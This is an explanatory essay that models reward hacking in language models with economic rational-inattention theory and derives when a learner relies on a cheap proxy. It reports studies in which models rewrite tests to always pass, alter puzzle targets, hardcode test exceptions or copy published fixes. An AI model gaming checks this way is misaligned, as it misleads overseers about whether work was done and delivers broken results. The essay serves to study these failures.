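# Rational inattention models of why learners favor low-cost reward signals

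## What is rational inattention, and what makes a reward signal cheap?

Rational inattention is an economic theory of how people decide what to learn before they act. It assumes that information is available but takes effort to absorb, so people attend to it only as far as better decisions justify the effort. The economist Christopher Sims proposed it to explain why households and firms respond slowly to freely available news. Machine learning has a similar problem, in that systems that learn from reward often come to rely on an easy property that goes along with success and neglect the one their designers intended. It is an open question whether rational inattention can describe that preference and predict when it will appear.

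In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to combine a set of numbers, using each exactly once, into an expression that equals a target. With the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, one answer is 3 × 7 + 5. The puzzle came as two program files, and the model could edit both. One held the numbers, the target and a blank for the expression, and the other held a test of the result. The model earned a reward of 1 if the test returned True and 0 if not. It could therefore earn the same reward by filling in 3 × 7 + 5, by changing the target to 15 and writing 3 + 5 + 7, or by rewriting the test so that it always returned True.

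In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each possible response to a situation. Training adjusts the policy to increase a number called the *reward*. Here the policy is the language model and the response is the code it writes. The *verifier* is the program or model that determines whether a response earns reward, in this case the test file. Training with an automatic verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The *intended feature* is the property the designer wants to reward, here a valid expression that equals the original target. A *proxy* is a different property that often occurs with the intended feature and so predicts reward, such as the test returning True. *Reward hacking* is earning high reward without doing what the designer meant to encourage. Khalifa and colleagues count a response as a hack when the test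 passes but the expression is wrong.

Ordinary coding tasks leave similar gaps. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a verifier that runs only visible tests can reward code that does not do its job. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) give the example of a function that checks for prime numbers and a faulty test that expects it to reject 7. The model adds a line that returns False when the input is 7. They also built sets of tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. In 2025, GPT-5 passed 76% of one set. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, according to a report covered by Cawley (2026) in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

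Nearly every reward has a loophole, so the existence of one explains little by itself. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. They proved that when every policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, a pair is unhackable only if the two rewards rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. Learners differ in whether they exploit a loophole. When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models on the puzzle with the same reward, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at arithmetic.

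### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties that affect whether a network uses a feature. *Predictivity* is how often the feature agrees with the label or reward in training. In their synthetic data, each feature is a number whose sign points to one of two classes, and its predictivity is the probability that the sign matches the correct class. *Availability* is how easily a given learner can extract and use the feature. It matters because networks rely on some features more than the statistics alone would justify. For example, image classifiers tend to rely on texture where people rely on shape, and may mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of its wrinkled skin. The definition would be circular if a feature counted as available merely because a network used it, so Hermann and colleagues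 first specified what should make a feature easier to extract, such as its size in the image, and then measured how much networks used it.

In the arithmetic puzzle, the two routes to reward are almost equally predictive, since writing a correct expression and rewriting the test both produce a pass. They differ in availability, which depends on the learner. Khalifa and colleagues took models that had not learned to cheat and first fine-tuned them on about 15,600 worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained a cheat. The reward and the loophole were unchanged, but several models now learned to cheat within 100 steps of reward training. One ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles, while another of similar size stayed near zero. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment with demonstrations of which 10% showed a hack, and likewise found that training on the test result alone quickly led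 to exploitation. A simpler explanation for the fine-tuning result is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a policy already sometimes produces, and the fine-tuning made cheating one of those behaviors. This also counts as availability in the broad sense, but it is not obviously a matter of information.

The difficulty of the intended route seems to matter as much as the ease of the proxy. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a rule that separates eastbound from westbound trains, for example that trains with a red car go east. Their verifier checked only whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains also passed. Across all models, they counted 40 such shortcuts in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. In *Coding or Cheating*, Gui (2026) saw a similar pattern in 20 repair tasks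 from large software projects. Models typically began with honest attempts of their own and searched the project's history for the published fix once they stalled.

One of Helff and colleagues' results is harder to explain by cost. Raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its shortcuts from 0 to 84, even though extra reasoning should make the real rule easier to find. Perhaps it also made the loophole easier to find.

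Machine learning researchers have made a similar argument in nearly economic terms. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines language models that learn to give medical advice from a checklist. A second model marks each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks. Correctly judging how urgent a case is can earn the same reward as a reminder to drink water, although the judgment needs clinical reasoning that the model being trained does not reliably have and the reminder takes almost no effort. The researchers checked this incentive before any training by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a concrete item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Training then raised a small model's checklist score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctor-written criteria that were not used in training fell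 from 54.1 to 26.0.

The paper calls the cheap behavior the rational one, but the reward in its argument doesn't include cost. A policy that maximized only the checklist score would satisfy both items and collect both rewards. The only reason to satisfy just one is that their costs differ, and the argument relies on that difference without including it in the objective. Rational inattention is one way to add cost to the objective.

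### Sims's proposal

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modeled a person's actions as depending on events only through a communication channel with finite capacity. These terms come from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, in which the capacity of a channel, such as a telephone line or cable, is the greatest rate at which it can carry information.

Sims wanted to explain why economic behavior is sluggish. Economists had attributed this to the costs of changing prices, delays in the arrival of news and similar mechanisms. In *Rational Inattention* (2006), Sims objected that these explanations match the data only with elaborate assumptions that are hard to connect to observation or intuition. He started instead from the fact that people come across far more relevant information than they respond to. An investor can read about any number of companies in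 the newspaper at almost no expense, but probably does not use most of that information. In *Rational Inattention and Monetary Economics* (2010), Sims defined rational inattention as theory that recognizes people's finite capacity to process information.

The person in the theory makes two choices. *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field by Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), gives the example of an employer considering a job applicant. She first decides what to look into and how closely. This determines how likely she is to form each impression, given how good the applicant really is. She then receives an impression, revises her belief by Bayes' rule, and hires or rejects the applicant, whichever now looks better. Because she considers the second choice when making the first, she puts no effort into distinctions that would not change her decision.

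Other models of costly information typically let people choose only how much of one kind of signal to get. Sims's theory lets them choose a signal of any form, so they partly choose which mistakes they make. The employer rarely turns away an excellent applicant or hires a terrible one, but she often misjudges borderline applicants.

### Entropy, mutual information and the objective

To charge for learning, the theory needs a measure of how much someone has learned. Shannon's measure starts from *entropy*, the uncertainty in a set of probabilities:

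H(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats, or one bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.325 nats, because its result is fairly predictable.

*Mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from observing another:

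I(y; x) = H(x) − E[H(x|y)]

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of sight and a friend reports the result, correctly nine times in ten. The listener's uncertainty is 0.693 nats before the report. Afterward, the listener is 90% sure of one side, and 0.325 nats of uncertainty remain. The report carries the difference, 0.368 nats (0.53 bits) of information about the coin. A report that is right half the time carries no information, and one that is always right carries the full 0.693 nats.

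The objective of a rationally inattentive learner, in words, is expected reward minus the price of information times the amount of information. In symbols, it chooses how its response y depends on the situation x so as to maximize

E[U(y, x)] − λ I(y; x)

where U is the reward and λ is the *information cost*, the price in reward units of one nat. The learner has no say in how often each situation comes up, only in how its responses vary with the situation. A learner that gives the same response everywhere pays nothing.

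To illustrate the trade-off with the coin, suppose a correct call earns a reward of 1, a wrong call earns 0, λ is 0.5, and the caller chooses how reliable a report to get.

| Reliability of the report | Information (nats) | Expected reward | Cost of information | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 75% | 0.131 | 0.75 | 0.065 | 0.685 |
| 88% | 0.326 | 0.88 | 0.163 | 0.717 |
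| 90% | 0.368 | 0.90 | 0.184 | 0.716 |
| 100% | 0.693 | 1.00 | 0.347 | 0.653 |

The caller could become certain which choice is right, but does better by accepting some errors. If r is the *stakes*, the difference in reward between a right and a wrong choice, the general solution that Maćkowiak and colleagues give reduces in this symmetric case to a reliability of e^(r/λ) / (1 + e^(r/λ)), about 88% for these numbers. The optimal error rate therefore depends on the ratio of stakes to information cost. When one response is already likely to be right, a high enough information cost can make it best to learn nothing more, so a learner might come to ignore the intended feature altogether.

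The formula assigns the same cost to every nat of information, whatever it is about. Sims noted in 2006 that a clinical trial, a focus group and a step outside to check for rain can each settle an even-odds question and so yield one bit, but that it doesn't help to treat these bits as drawn from a common capacity. The formula likewise gives a nat about whether a program is correct the same cost as a nat about whether its tests pass. It does not yet include availability, which made the proxy attractive in the coding cases.

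### A fixed capacity or a price

Sims's 2003 version set a hard limit, I(y; x) ≤ κ, rather than a price, and let the person do as well as possible within it. Later work, including Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay's in 2015, more often charges λ per unit and lets the amount vary. The two approaches are closely related because a binding limit has a shadow price, the reward that one more unit of capacity would bring. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) accordingly interprets the price as the value of a manager's attention for other tasks.

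The two models differ in how accuracy responds to incentives. A caller with a fixed capacity of 0.368 nats calls the coin correctly 90% of the time whether the prize is 1 or 100. A caller who pays 0.5 per nat is right 73% of the time for a prize of 0.5, 88% for a prize of 1 and 98% for a prize of 2. Under a fixed capacity, higher stakes can shift attention from one matter to another but cannot increase the total.

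People mostly behave as if attention had a cost rather than a fixed limit. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, reanalyzed an experiment in which participants judged whether 49 or 51 of 100 balls on a screen were red. As the prize for a correct answer rose from 5 to 95 points, with each point adding to the chance of winning a fixed sum, the share of correct answers rose from 67% to 75%. If a fixed capacity were their only limit, participants would have looked just as carefully at low stakes, since doing so would have earned them more. In a task of judging angles, however, larger rewards did not reliably improve accuracy, possibly because extra effort does little to sharpen visual perception. Economists have also run the same kind of test on an image classifier.

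### Behavior "as if" information had a price

Maćkowiak and colleagues describe rational inattention as an "as-if model". It describes the behavior people settle into, however they get there, and doesn't require them to calculate the best way to allocate their attention. That calculation is harder than the original decision, so people who are too limited to solve the original decision can hardly be expected to do it. The model suits decisions that recur. For example, a personnel manager who goes through hundreds of CVs a day knows which lines to read, whether she once worked this out or learned it from experience. The model is a poor guide to behavior in rare situations, such as what a driver will notice when the car in front bursts a tire.

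Only the as-if reading makes sense for a trained policy. Training adjusts the policy's parameters toward whatever earned reward across many tasks, and no step has to weigh the value of extra information against an information cost. The claim would be that the trained policy behaves much as if something had made that comparison. The λ inferred from this behavior is a *pseudo-cost*, and it need not match any real use of computing time or memory.

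A modeler who can choose a new cost function for every behavior can fit any behavior without predicting it. The theory is informative only if the same cost function still fits when the stakes change or when a feature becomes more or less reliable.

*Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds an information cost to a reinforcement learning agent, whose actions then depend on its situation only to the extent that the extra reward justifies the cost. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) draws on rational inattention to model the limited attention of the people whose comparisons are used to learn a reward. No published study appears to have fitted the theory to a policy's own choice between an intended feature and a proxy, so any prediction about whether information costs lead a policy to prefer the proxy is for now derived from the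 formula.

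## When does a rationally inattentive learner rely on the proxy alone?

We can answer this question with a small model if it treats the two features differently. Sims's formula applies the same penalty to every nat of information, so we have to add the difference in availability by assuming that the learner reads the proxy without penalty and incurs a penalty of λ for each nat beyond that. The results below are derived from published theory.

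Suppose a coding policy has two candidate fixes for a bug, exactly one of which is correct, with equal probability for each. Submitting the correct fix earns r, and submitting the other earns nothing. The visible tests pass for only one fix, and that fix is the correct one with probability p, which is above one half. The test result is the proxy. The intended feature is whether a fix works, and learning more about that takes effortful analysis. For now, we assume the reward has no noise, so the only reason to rely on the proxy is that it takes no effort and is usually right.

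Information that takes no attention to acquire changes the learner's starting belief. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, treat anything a decision-maker already knows this way, such as the price of each product. Here the learner sees the test results and starts out believing with probability p that the favored fix is correct. It can *follow* the proxy at once, or first use attention to learn more and then possibly *override* the proxy by submitting the other fix.

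### Deriving the threshold

A rationally inattentive learner gathers only information that could change its choice. Matějka and McKay proved in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* that it therefore holds only one belief for each action it takes. So this learner needs at most two beliefs, one at which it follows the proxy and one at which it overrides the proxy.

Let q be the learner's belief, after any analysis, that the proxy is right. Following then has an expected reward of rq, and overriding has an expected reward of r(1 − q). The amount of information bought is the fall in entropy from H(p) to the average of H(q). Since H(p) is the same whatever the learner does, the problem is to maximize the average of these two quantities, weighted by how often the learner takes each action:

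Following: F(q) = rq + λH(q)

Overriding: O(q) = r(1 − q) + λH(q)

Caplin and Dean (2013), in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, call these the net utilities of the two actions and solve the problem graphically. They plot both curves against q, pick a point on each, and join the points with a straight line. The height of the line at q = p is the value of the plan those points represent, apart from the constant λH(p). This works because the learner's later beliefs must average to its starting belief. A learner that is 95% sure of the proxy may become more or less sure, but it cannot expect to become less sure on average.

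The best plan uses the highest such line, which touches both curves from above. The curves are mirror images of each other around q = 1/2, so the line is horizontal and touches each curve at its peak. At the peak of F the slope is zero:

r + λ ln((1 − q)/q) = 0

Solving for q gives

q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−r/λ))

A learner that acquires information therefore ends up assigning probability q* or 1 − q* to the proxy being right. It follows the proxy in the first case and overrides it in the second. Either way, the fix it submits is correct with probability q*, the same reliability the coin caller chose without a proxy.

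Two beliefs can average to p only if p lies between them. If p is at or above q*, the learner can do no better than to follow the proxy without looking further. It therefore ignores the intended feature whenever

ln(p/(1 − p)) ≥ r/λ

The left side is the log odds that the proxy is right, and the right side is the stakes divided by the information cost.

### Working the numbers

Suppose the stakes are r = 1, the information cost is λ = 0.25 and the proxy is right 95% of the time. The proxy's log odds are 2.94, which is below r/λ = 4, so the learner acquires more information and its accuracy rises to 98.2%. If it overrides the proxy in a share w of cases, then 0.982(1 − w) + 0.018w must equal the proxy's accuracy of 0.95, so w is about 3.3%. These overrides catch 65% of the proxy's errors, and the learner rejects a correct proxy less than once in a thousand times.

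Raising λ to 0.35 lowers r/λ to 2.86, just below the log odds, so the learner follows the proxy every time and is right 95% of the time. The learner switches to this behavior when λ reaches about 0.34.

| Information cost (λ) | Accuracy | Share of cases in which the learner overrides the proxy | Share of the proxy's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99.995% | 5.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.20 | 99.3% | 4.4% | 87% |
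| 0.25 | 98.2% | 3.3% | 65% |
| 0.30 | 96.6% | 1.7% | 32% |
| 0.33 | 95.4% | 0.4% | 8% |
| 0.35 | 95.0% | 0 | 0 |

Even when the learner acquires information beyond the proxy, the net gain is small. At λ = 0.25, the information raises expected reward by 0.032 and the information cost is 0.027, so the net gain is about 0.005. If training responds only weakly to differences of that size, a real policy might rely on the proxy alone at values of λ well below 0.34.

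A better proxy does not necessarily make the learner more accurate. At λ = 0.25, accuracy is 98.2% whether the proxy is right 60%, 80% or 95% of the time. As the proxy improves from 60% to 95%, the learner acquires less information (0.11 nats instead of 0.58) and overrides the proxy less often (3.3% of the time instead of 40%). Accuracy rises only once the proxy is right more than 98.2% of the time, and by then the learner has stopped using the intended feature. Caplin and Dean call the general property "locally invariant posteriors". For a designer, it means that measured accuracy can stay constant while the policy shifts almost entirely to the proxy.

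### Why reliance becomes complete

As the information cost rises toward 0.34, the learner overrides the proxy less often, so its reliance on the proxy grows gradually. Once the cost reaches 0.34, the learner stops overriding the proxy entirely and catches none of the proxy's errors.

Slight doubt about the proxy has no value to the learner because it doesn't change what the learner does. If analysis lowers its confidence from 95% to 80%, it still submits the same fix. A finding is useful only if it lowers confidence below 50%, which takes strong evidence because the proxy is right 19 times in 20. The learner can plan to make such findings less often, but this reduces the benefit and the information penalty in about the same proportion. At λ = 0.35, each override of the best available kind adds 0.88 to expected reward but carries an information penalty of at least 0.91. Overriding the proxy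 therefore leaves the learner worse off, however rarely it does so, and its best policy is to always follow the proxy.

### The general formula for choices

The two-feature model is a special case of a formula that Matějka and McKay derived for any number of actions. If action i has payoff vᵢ in the situation at hand, the learner chooses it with probability

P(i | v) = Pᵢ e^(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ Pⱼ e^(vⱼ/λ)

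Here Pᵢ is how often the learner chooses action i across all situations. Without these weights, the expression is the multinomial logit, a standard model of choice in which better options are more likely but not certain. The weights shift choices toward actions that looked good before the learner examined anything. They are part of the solution to the optimization problem, so the modeler cannot set them freely. As information becomes harder to acquire, choices depend less on actual payoffs and more on these weights.

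In the example with λ = 0.25, the weights are 0.967 for following the proxy and 0.033 for overriding it. When the proxy is wrong, overriding earns a reward of 1 and following earns 0. The formula then gives a 65% chance of an override, which matches the table. The tilt toward the proxy has the same effect as a bonus for agreeing with it, equal to λ times the logarithm of the ratio of the weights. Here the bonus is 0.84, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The learner behaves as if it strongly preferred to pass visible tests, although its reward includes no bonus for passing them.

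Maćkowiak and colleagues describe the same pattern in hiring, with group membership as the free proxy. An employer who sees an applicant's gender or race before anything else may start with a higher or lower expectation, which affects how she looks at the rest of the application. In their example, a good applicant is worth 0.5 more than leaving the job unfilled and a bad one 0.5 less. Once the group's average is about 0.4 above or below the value of an unfilled job, she hires or rejects the applicant without looking at the individual.

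Matějka and McKay's formula also differs from the ordinary logit in how it treats duplicates. In the ordinary logit, adding a second bus of another color to a choice between a bus and a train lowers the probability of taking the train. A rationally inattentive traveler who knows that the buses are equivalent treats them as one option. By the same reasoning, this learner would be no more likely to fake a test result if it had ten equivalent ways to do so than if it had one. That seems doubtful for a trained policy, which may be more likely to discover a loophole that it can exploit in many ways.

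### Options the learner never considers

A weight Pᵢ can be exactly zero. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets, and Stochastic Choice*, showed that a rationally inattentive person considers only some of the available options, called the *consideration set*. Earlier models often assumed such a set, but in this model it follows from the cost of information.

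The logit formula cannot determine the set alone. As Dean (2022), in *Rational Inattention Lecture 2*, points out, choosing any one option every time satisfies the formula, however poor the option is. A second condition has to show that adding a neglected option would not help. For a learner that always follows the proxy, the condition is

p e^(−r/λ) + (1 − p) e^(r/λ) ≤ 1

The two terms cover the cases where the proxy is right and where it is wrong. For a proxy that is right 95% of the time and stakes of 1, the left side is 0.93 at λ = 0.35, so overriding the proxy stays outside the consideration set. At λ = 0.25 the left side is 2.75, and the learner should consider overriding. Rearranging the inequality gives the threshold derived above.

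Dean also gives a rule for choosing among many options when exactly one is good. The learner ranks the options by their initial probability of being good and considers those above a cutoff, which depends on the stakes and the information cost. Suppose the visible tests leave four candidate fixes with probabilities of 60%, 25%, 9% and 6%. With stakes of 1, the learner considers all four at an information cost of 0.3, three at 0.4 and two at 0.5. At information costs above about 1.14, it submits the most likely fix without further analysis. The learner learns nothing about the quality of the fixes it leaves out, so it would miss an excellent fix that looked unpromising.

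An option can drop out even if its average value is no lower than the others'. Matějka and McKay consider a traveler choosing between a red bus, a blue bus and a train. Each bus is worth 1 if fast and 0 if slow, with equal chances, and the train is always worth 0.5, so all three have the same expected value. If the information cost is 0.4 and the correlation between the buses' speeds is −0.5, the second condition implies that the traveler never takes the train, even though both buses are slow one time in eight. She does better to use her attention to find out which bus is faster.

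Adding an option can also make a previously ignored one worth choosing. Matějka and McKay describe someone who ignores an action until a riskier one becomes available. The risky action makes it worth learning about the situation, and the person can use the same information to decide when to take the ignored action. In the example with the two fixes, a learner with λ = 0.35 never overrides a 95% proxy. Checking the tests carefully becomes worthwhile if the learner can also release the favored fix to all users at once, which earns 3 if the tests are right and loses 3 if they are wrong. The learner then submits the other fix in nearly every case where the tests are wrong, even though the proxy and λ are unchanged. Reliance on the proxy can therefore depend on what else the learner could do with the information, as well as on the learner and the two features.

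### Several proxies

A learner often has more than one proxy for success that takes little attention to observe. If the proxies make independent errors, their log odds add when the proxies agree and subtract when they disagree. The learner ignores the intended feature whenever the absolute value of the combined log odds is at least r/λ.

Suppose two proxies take no effort to observe, each is right 85% of the time, and λ is 0.35. Each has log odds of 1.73, below the threshold of 2.86, so the learner would still analyze the fixes if it had only one. When the two agree, which happens in about 75% of cases, their combined log odds are 3.47 and the learner follows them without further analysis. When they disagree, their log odds cancel and the learner relies entirely on its own analysis.

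The second proxy raises overall accuracy from 94.6% to 96.4%, but the learner now studies the intended feature in only a quarter of cases and never catches an error that both proxies share. These shared errors occur in 2.25% of all cases and account for more than half of the learner's mistakes. Two weak proxies can therefore lead the learner to skip the intended feature when neither would alone, and a designer who checked them one at a time would miss this.

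The result depends on the proxies' errors being independent. If the second proxy copies the first, their agreement adds no evidence and the total stays at 1.73. A learner that mistook the copy for independent evidence would stop analyzing the fixes and be right only 85% of the time.

### Unequal payoffs

The basic model assumes that a correct override gains as much as a mistaken one loses. Let a be the reward lost by overriding a proxy that is right, and b the reward gained by overriding one that is wrong. The learner then ignores the intended feature when

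p ≥ (1 − e^(−b/λ)) / (1 − e^(−(a+b)/λ))

When a and b both equal r, this reduces to the earlier threshold. At λ = 0.35 and payoffs of 1, the threshold is 94.6%, so the learner relies fully on a 95% proxy. Doubling b raises the threshold to 99.7%, so the learner goes back to analyzing the fixes and catches 94% of the proxy's errors. Doubling a instead lowers the threshold slightly, to 94.3%, and the learner still relies fully on the proxy.

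Whether the learner checks the proxy therefore depends mostly on how much reward is at stake in the cases where the proxy fails. Doubling both a and b, which is equivalent to halving the information cost, would restore learning too, but nearly all of the effect would come from b. Halving b has the opposite effect. At λ = 0.25, it lowers the threshold from 98.2% to 86.7%, so a learner that had been checking a 95% proxy stops.

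### What the model assumes

The learner in this model knows each action's payoff in every situation and is uncertain only about which situation it is in. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, drops that assumption and adds a cost for learning what the options are. For example, a health insurance shopper may know neither what each plan covers nor what illnesses lie ahead. The learner then has some chance of choosing any option, even one that is worse in every situation, because the cost of learning enough to rule it out completely would be too high.

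Engh's formula also pulls choices toward options the person encounters often. With λ = 0.35, both fixes equally common, and the cost of telling them apart set at a tenth of λ, the formula gives an override in 1.7% of cases, while the basic model gives none. The basic model's exact zero therefore depends on the payoffs being known. If a trained policy has incomplete information about what its own responses contain, its threshold would probably be more gradual.

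The model also assumes a correct starting belief. Maćkowiak and colleagues note that the theory also works with mistaken beliefs, but that these do more damage because they misdirect attention as well as judgment. Suppose a policy learns at λ = 0.35 that the tests are right 95% of the time, and their reliability later falls to 70%. If its belief stays at 95%, it keeps following the tests and its accuracy also falls to 70%. With a correct belief, it would have gone back to acquiring information, and its accuracy would have been 94.6%.

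Optimal choice is a stronger assumption for a trained policy than for the manager with hundreds of CVs, because a policy that never overrides the proxy never earns a reward for doing so. Dean mentions a standard way to compute the solution, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which illustrates the problem. It starts with a guess at how often the learner takes each action, applies the logit formula, averages the results to get new frequencies, and repeats. If the first guess is that the learner never overrides the proxy, that guess never changes, even at λ = 0.25, where the optimal override rate is 3.3%. If the algorithm starts from equal frequencies at λ = 0.35, overrides fall to 9.9% of cases after one round and keep shrinking, eventually by about 7.5% a round, without ever reaching zero. Training is a different procedure, but it might also leave a policy relying on the proxy alone when it should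 look further, or still moving toward full reliance when training ends.

Full reliance on the proxy therefore does not establish that information was too costly. Even if it was, the behavior gives only a lower bound on the cost. For example, always following a 95% proxy with stakes of 1 is consistent with both λ = 0.35 and λ = 35. Kristensen and Zhu find more generally that little can be inferred from choices about costs and beliefs when some options have zero probability. Raising the stakes would help separate the explanations, because a learner deterred by the cost should start overriding the proxy once the stakes are high enough, while one that is stuck should not.

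The learner prefers the proxy entirely because of the last assumption, that the proxy has no information cost. Suppose instead that the proxy also had an information cost of λ per nat. Reading a 95% proxy in full would take 0.69 nats but provide only 0.49 nats about which fix is correct. The learner could get those 0.49 nats directly at a lower information cost, so it would never use the proxy. It is still unsettled whether mutual information can measure differences in difficulty between features.

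## Can the economists' cost measure how hard a feature is to extract?

The standard form of the economists' cost, mutual information, cannot measure how hard a feature is to extract. It depends only on how likely the learner is to give each response in each situation, not on the work needed to get from the situation to the response. The previous section's model therefore had to assume that the proxy was free.

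Suppose one label equals a single bit of the input, and another equals the *parity* of twenty other bits, meaning whether the number of 1s among them is odd or even. If the bits are independent fair coin tosses, a response that tracks either label perfectly carries 0.693 nats of information. But finding the parity requires all twenty bits, because any nineteen of them leave odd and even equally likely.

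The standard model therefore makes the odd prediction that, when the two features compete, the single bit gets no advantage from being easy to read. Suppose the bit agrees with the rewarded answer 90% of the time and the parity 95% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the parity is right 68% of the time. With stakes of 1 and λ = 0.35, Matějka and McKay's formula predicts that the learner sides with the parity in 73.5% of these cases. If both features were right 90% of the time, the learner would side with each equally often.

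People face the same kind of difference. Walker-Jones (2019), in *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance*, describes a screen of 100 balls in ten rows, 51 of them blue. A viewer can almost tell at a glance which color has the majority if blue balls fill the top five rows, but has to count if the colors are scattered.

### Why the formula ignores difficulty

Walker-Jones traces the problem to one of the axioms from which Shannon derived entropy. That axiom requires total uncertainty to be the same whether a person resolves it all at once or in stages. Suppose a screen is equally likely to show 40, 49, 51 or 60 red balls out of 100, and a person earns a prize for naming the majority color. The total uncertainty is 1.386 nats, half of it about which color has the majority and half about the exact count once the majority is known.

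The prize depends only on which color is in the majority. Being more accurate at 40 red balls than at 49 would require telling apart two screens with the same correct answer, which adds to the cost in the formula without any benefit. The optimal plan is therefore equally accurate on both screens, even though 40 is clearly easier. Economists call this property *invariance under compression* because merging situations with identical payoffs leaves behavior unchanged.

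The formula implies that a subtle bug is as hard for a coding policy to detect as a glaring one if missing either reduces the reward by the same amount.

### Where the Shannon cost fails for people

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) tested the theory in four experiments with students. The students saw 100 red and blue balls and chose between options whose payoffs depended on the number of red ones. They knew the probability of each count beforehand. They had no time limit, so they could have counted every ball, but very few did.

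In one experiment, 23 people judged whether the number of red balls on a screen was in the lower or upper half of a range centered near 50. The widest range was 41 to 60. Shannon's cost predicts the same accuracy at every count, but participants made more mistakes near the middle. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with each additional ball of distance from 50.

An earlier draft by Dean and Neligh (2017) also describes a version of the experiment in which the prediction held. Another 24 people looked at a grid of letters and had to find the most frequent one and report whether it came before or after N in the alphabet. Their accuracy did not depend on the letter's distance from N. The most frequent letter is presumably about equally hard to find whichever letter it is, so the Shannon cost may be adequate when all the relevant distinctions are similarly difficult. That condition fails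 when the proxy is easy to extract and the intended feature is hard.

Shannon's cost also predicts a stronger response to incentives than people show. Caplin and colleagues' test of fixed capacity used data from another of these experiments, in which 52 people faced prizes that rose 19-fold. Under Shannon's cost, the log odds of a correct answer should also have risen 19-fold, but they rose by only about 50%. With Dean and Neligh's best estimate of λ, the formula predicts accuracy of about 52% at the lowest prize and 79% at the highest, but actual accuracy was 67% and 75%.

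Individuals showed the same weak response to incentives as the group. Dean and Neligh compared each person's accuracy across pairs of prizes. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed a response significantly weaker than the formula predicts, and 8 showed a significantly stronger one. So the group's weak response isn't just a result of averaging over people with different costs, which could produce one even if every member followed the formula. If trained policies resemble people in this respect, raising the stakes would restore attention to the intended feature less than the previous section's formulas suggest.

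A third experiment comes close to the choice between following a proxy and looking further. For a prize of $10, 54 people distinguished 47 red balls from 53, as the probability of 47 rose from 50% to 60%, 75% and 85%. Participants knew this probability without looking, so it resembled a proxy. The model predicts that anyone whose accuracy at even odds was below the new probability would stop looking and always choose the likelier answer. Of the people predicted to stop, 35%, 27% and 29% did so at the three levels, compared with 0%, 7% and 13% of those predicted to keep looking. People predicted to stop were therefore more likely to do so, but most of them still chose the less likely answer at times.

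The results for an added option were more favorable. Twenty-eight people chose between a sure 50 points and an option that paid slightly more than 50 if there were 51 red balls and less if there were 49. When there were 51, they took the uncertain option 28% of the time. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, worth 100 points at 49 red balls and nothing at 51. With 51 red balls, people now took the original uncertain option 56% of the time. Matějka and McKay had predicted such an increase, which models with fixed attention rule out.

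People therefore seem to adjust their attention for the reasons the theory gives, but with a different cost function from the one it assumes. Economists have proposed several replacements for that function.

### A separate price for each feature

The most direct fix is to give each source of information its own cost. *Consumer choice under limited attention when alternatives have different information costs* (Huettner, Boyaci and Akcay, 2016) does this for shoppers who can learn about some products more easily than others. Its cost function distinguishes what a shopper learns about a product directly from what they infer about it from other products. The same distinction matters for a proxy, since passing tests gives some indirect evidence of correctness.

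Walker-Jones derives a similar cost by treating learning as a series of questions with different prices. Applied to a proxy a and an intended feature b, with the cheaper proxy first, it becomes

C = λ_a I(y; a) + λ_b I(y; b | a)

The first term is the cost of making the response y depend on the proxy. The second is the cost of making it depend on the intended feature beyond what the proxy reveals. If the two λ coefficients are equal, the terms add up to Sims's original cost. If λ_a is zero, the formula reduces to the model in the previous section.

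Intermediate prices give a result that neither extreme shows. The table uses the earlier example of two candidate fixes, with stakes of 1, a proxy that is right 95% of the time and λ_b = 0.35. The numbers come from the formula, not from an experiment.

| Price of the proxy (λ_a) | Share of cases in which the learner overrides the proxy | Share of the proxy's errors caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
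| 0 | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| 0.035 | 1.7% | 31% | 96.4% |
| 0.10 | 3.7% | 63% | 97.6% |
| 0.35 | 9.9% | 95% | 94.6% |

A learner relies completely on the proxy only when the proxy has no information cost. If it has any cost, a learner that always followed the proxy could reduce that cost by departing from it occasionally, because the first few departures sharply reduce how much information the responses carry about the proxy. The learner makes most of those departures where the proxy is wrong. A small cost on the proxy therefore makes this learner more accurate, although it lowers the learner's reward net of information costs.

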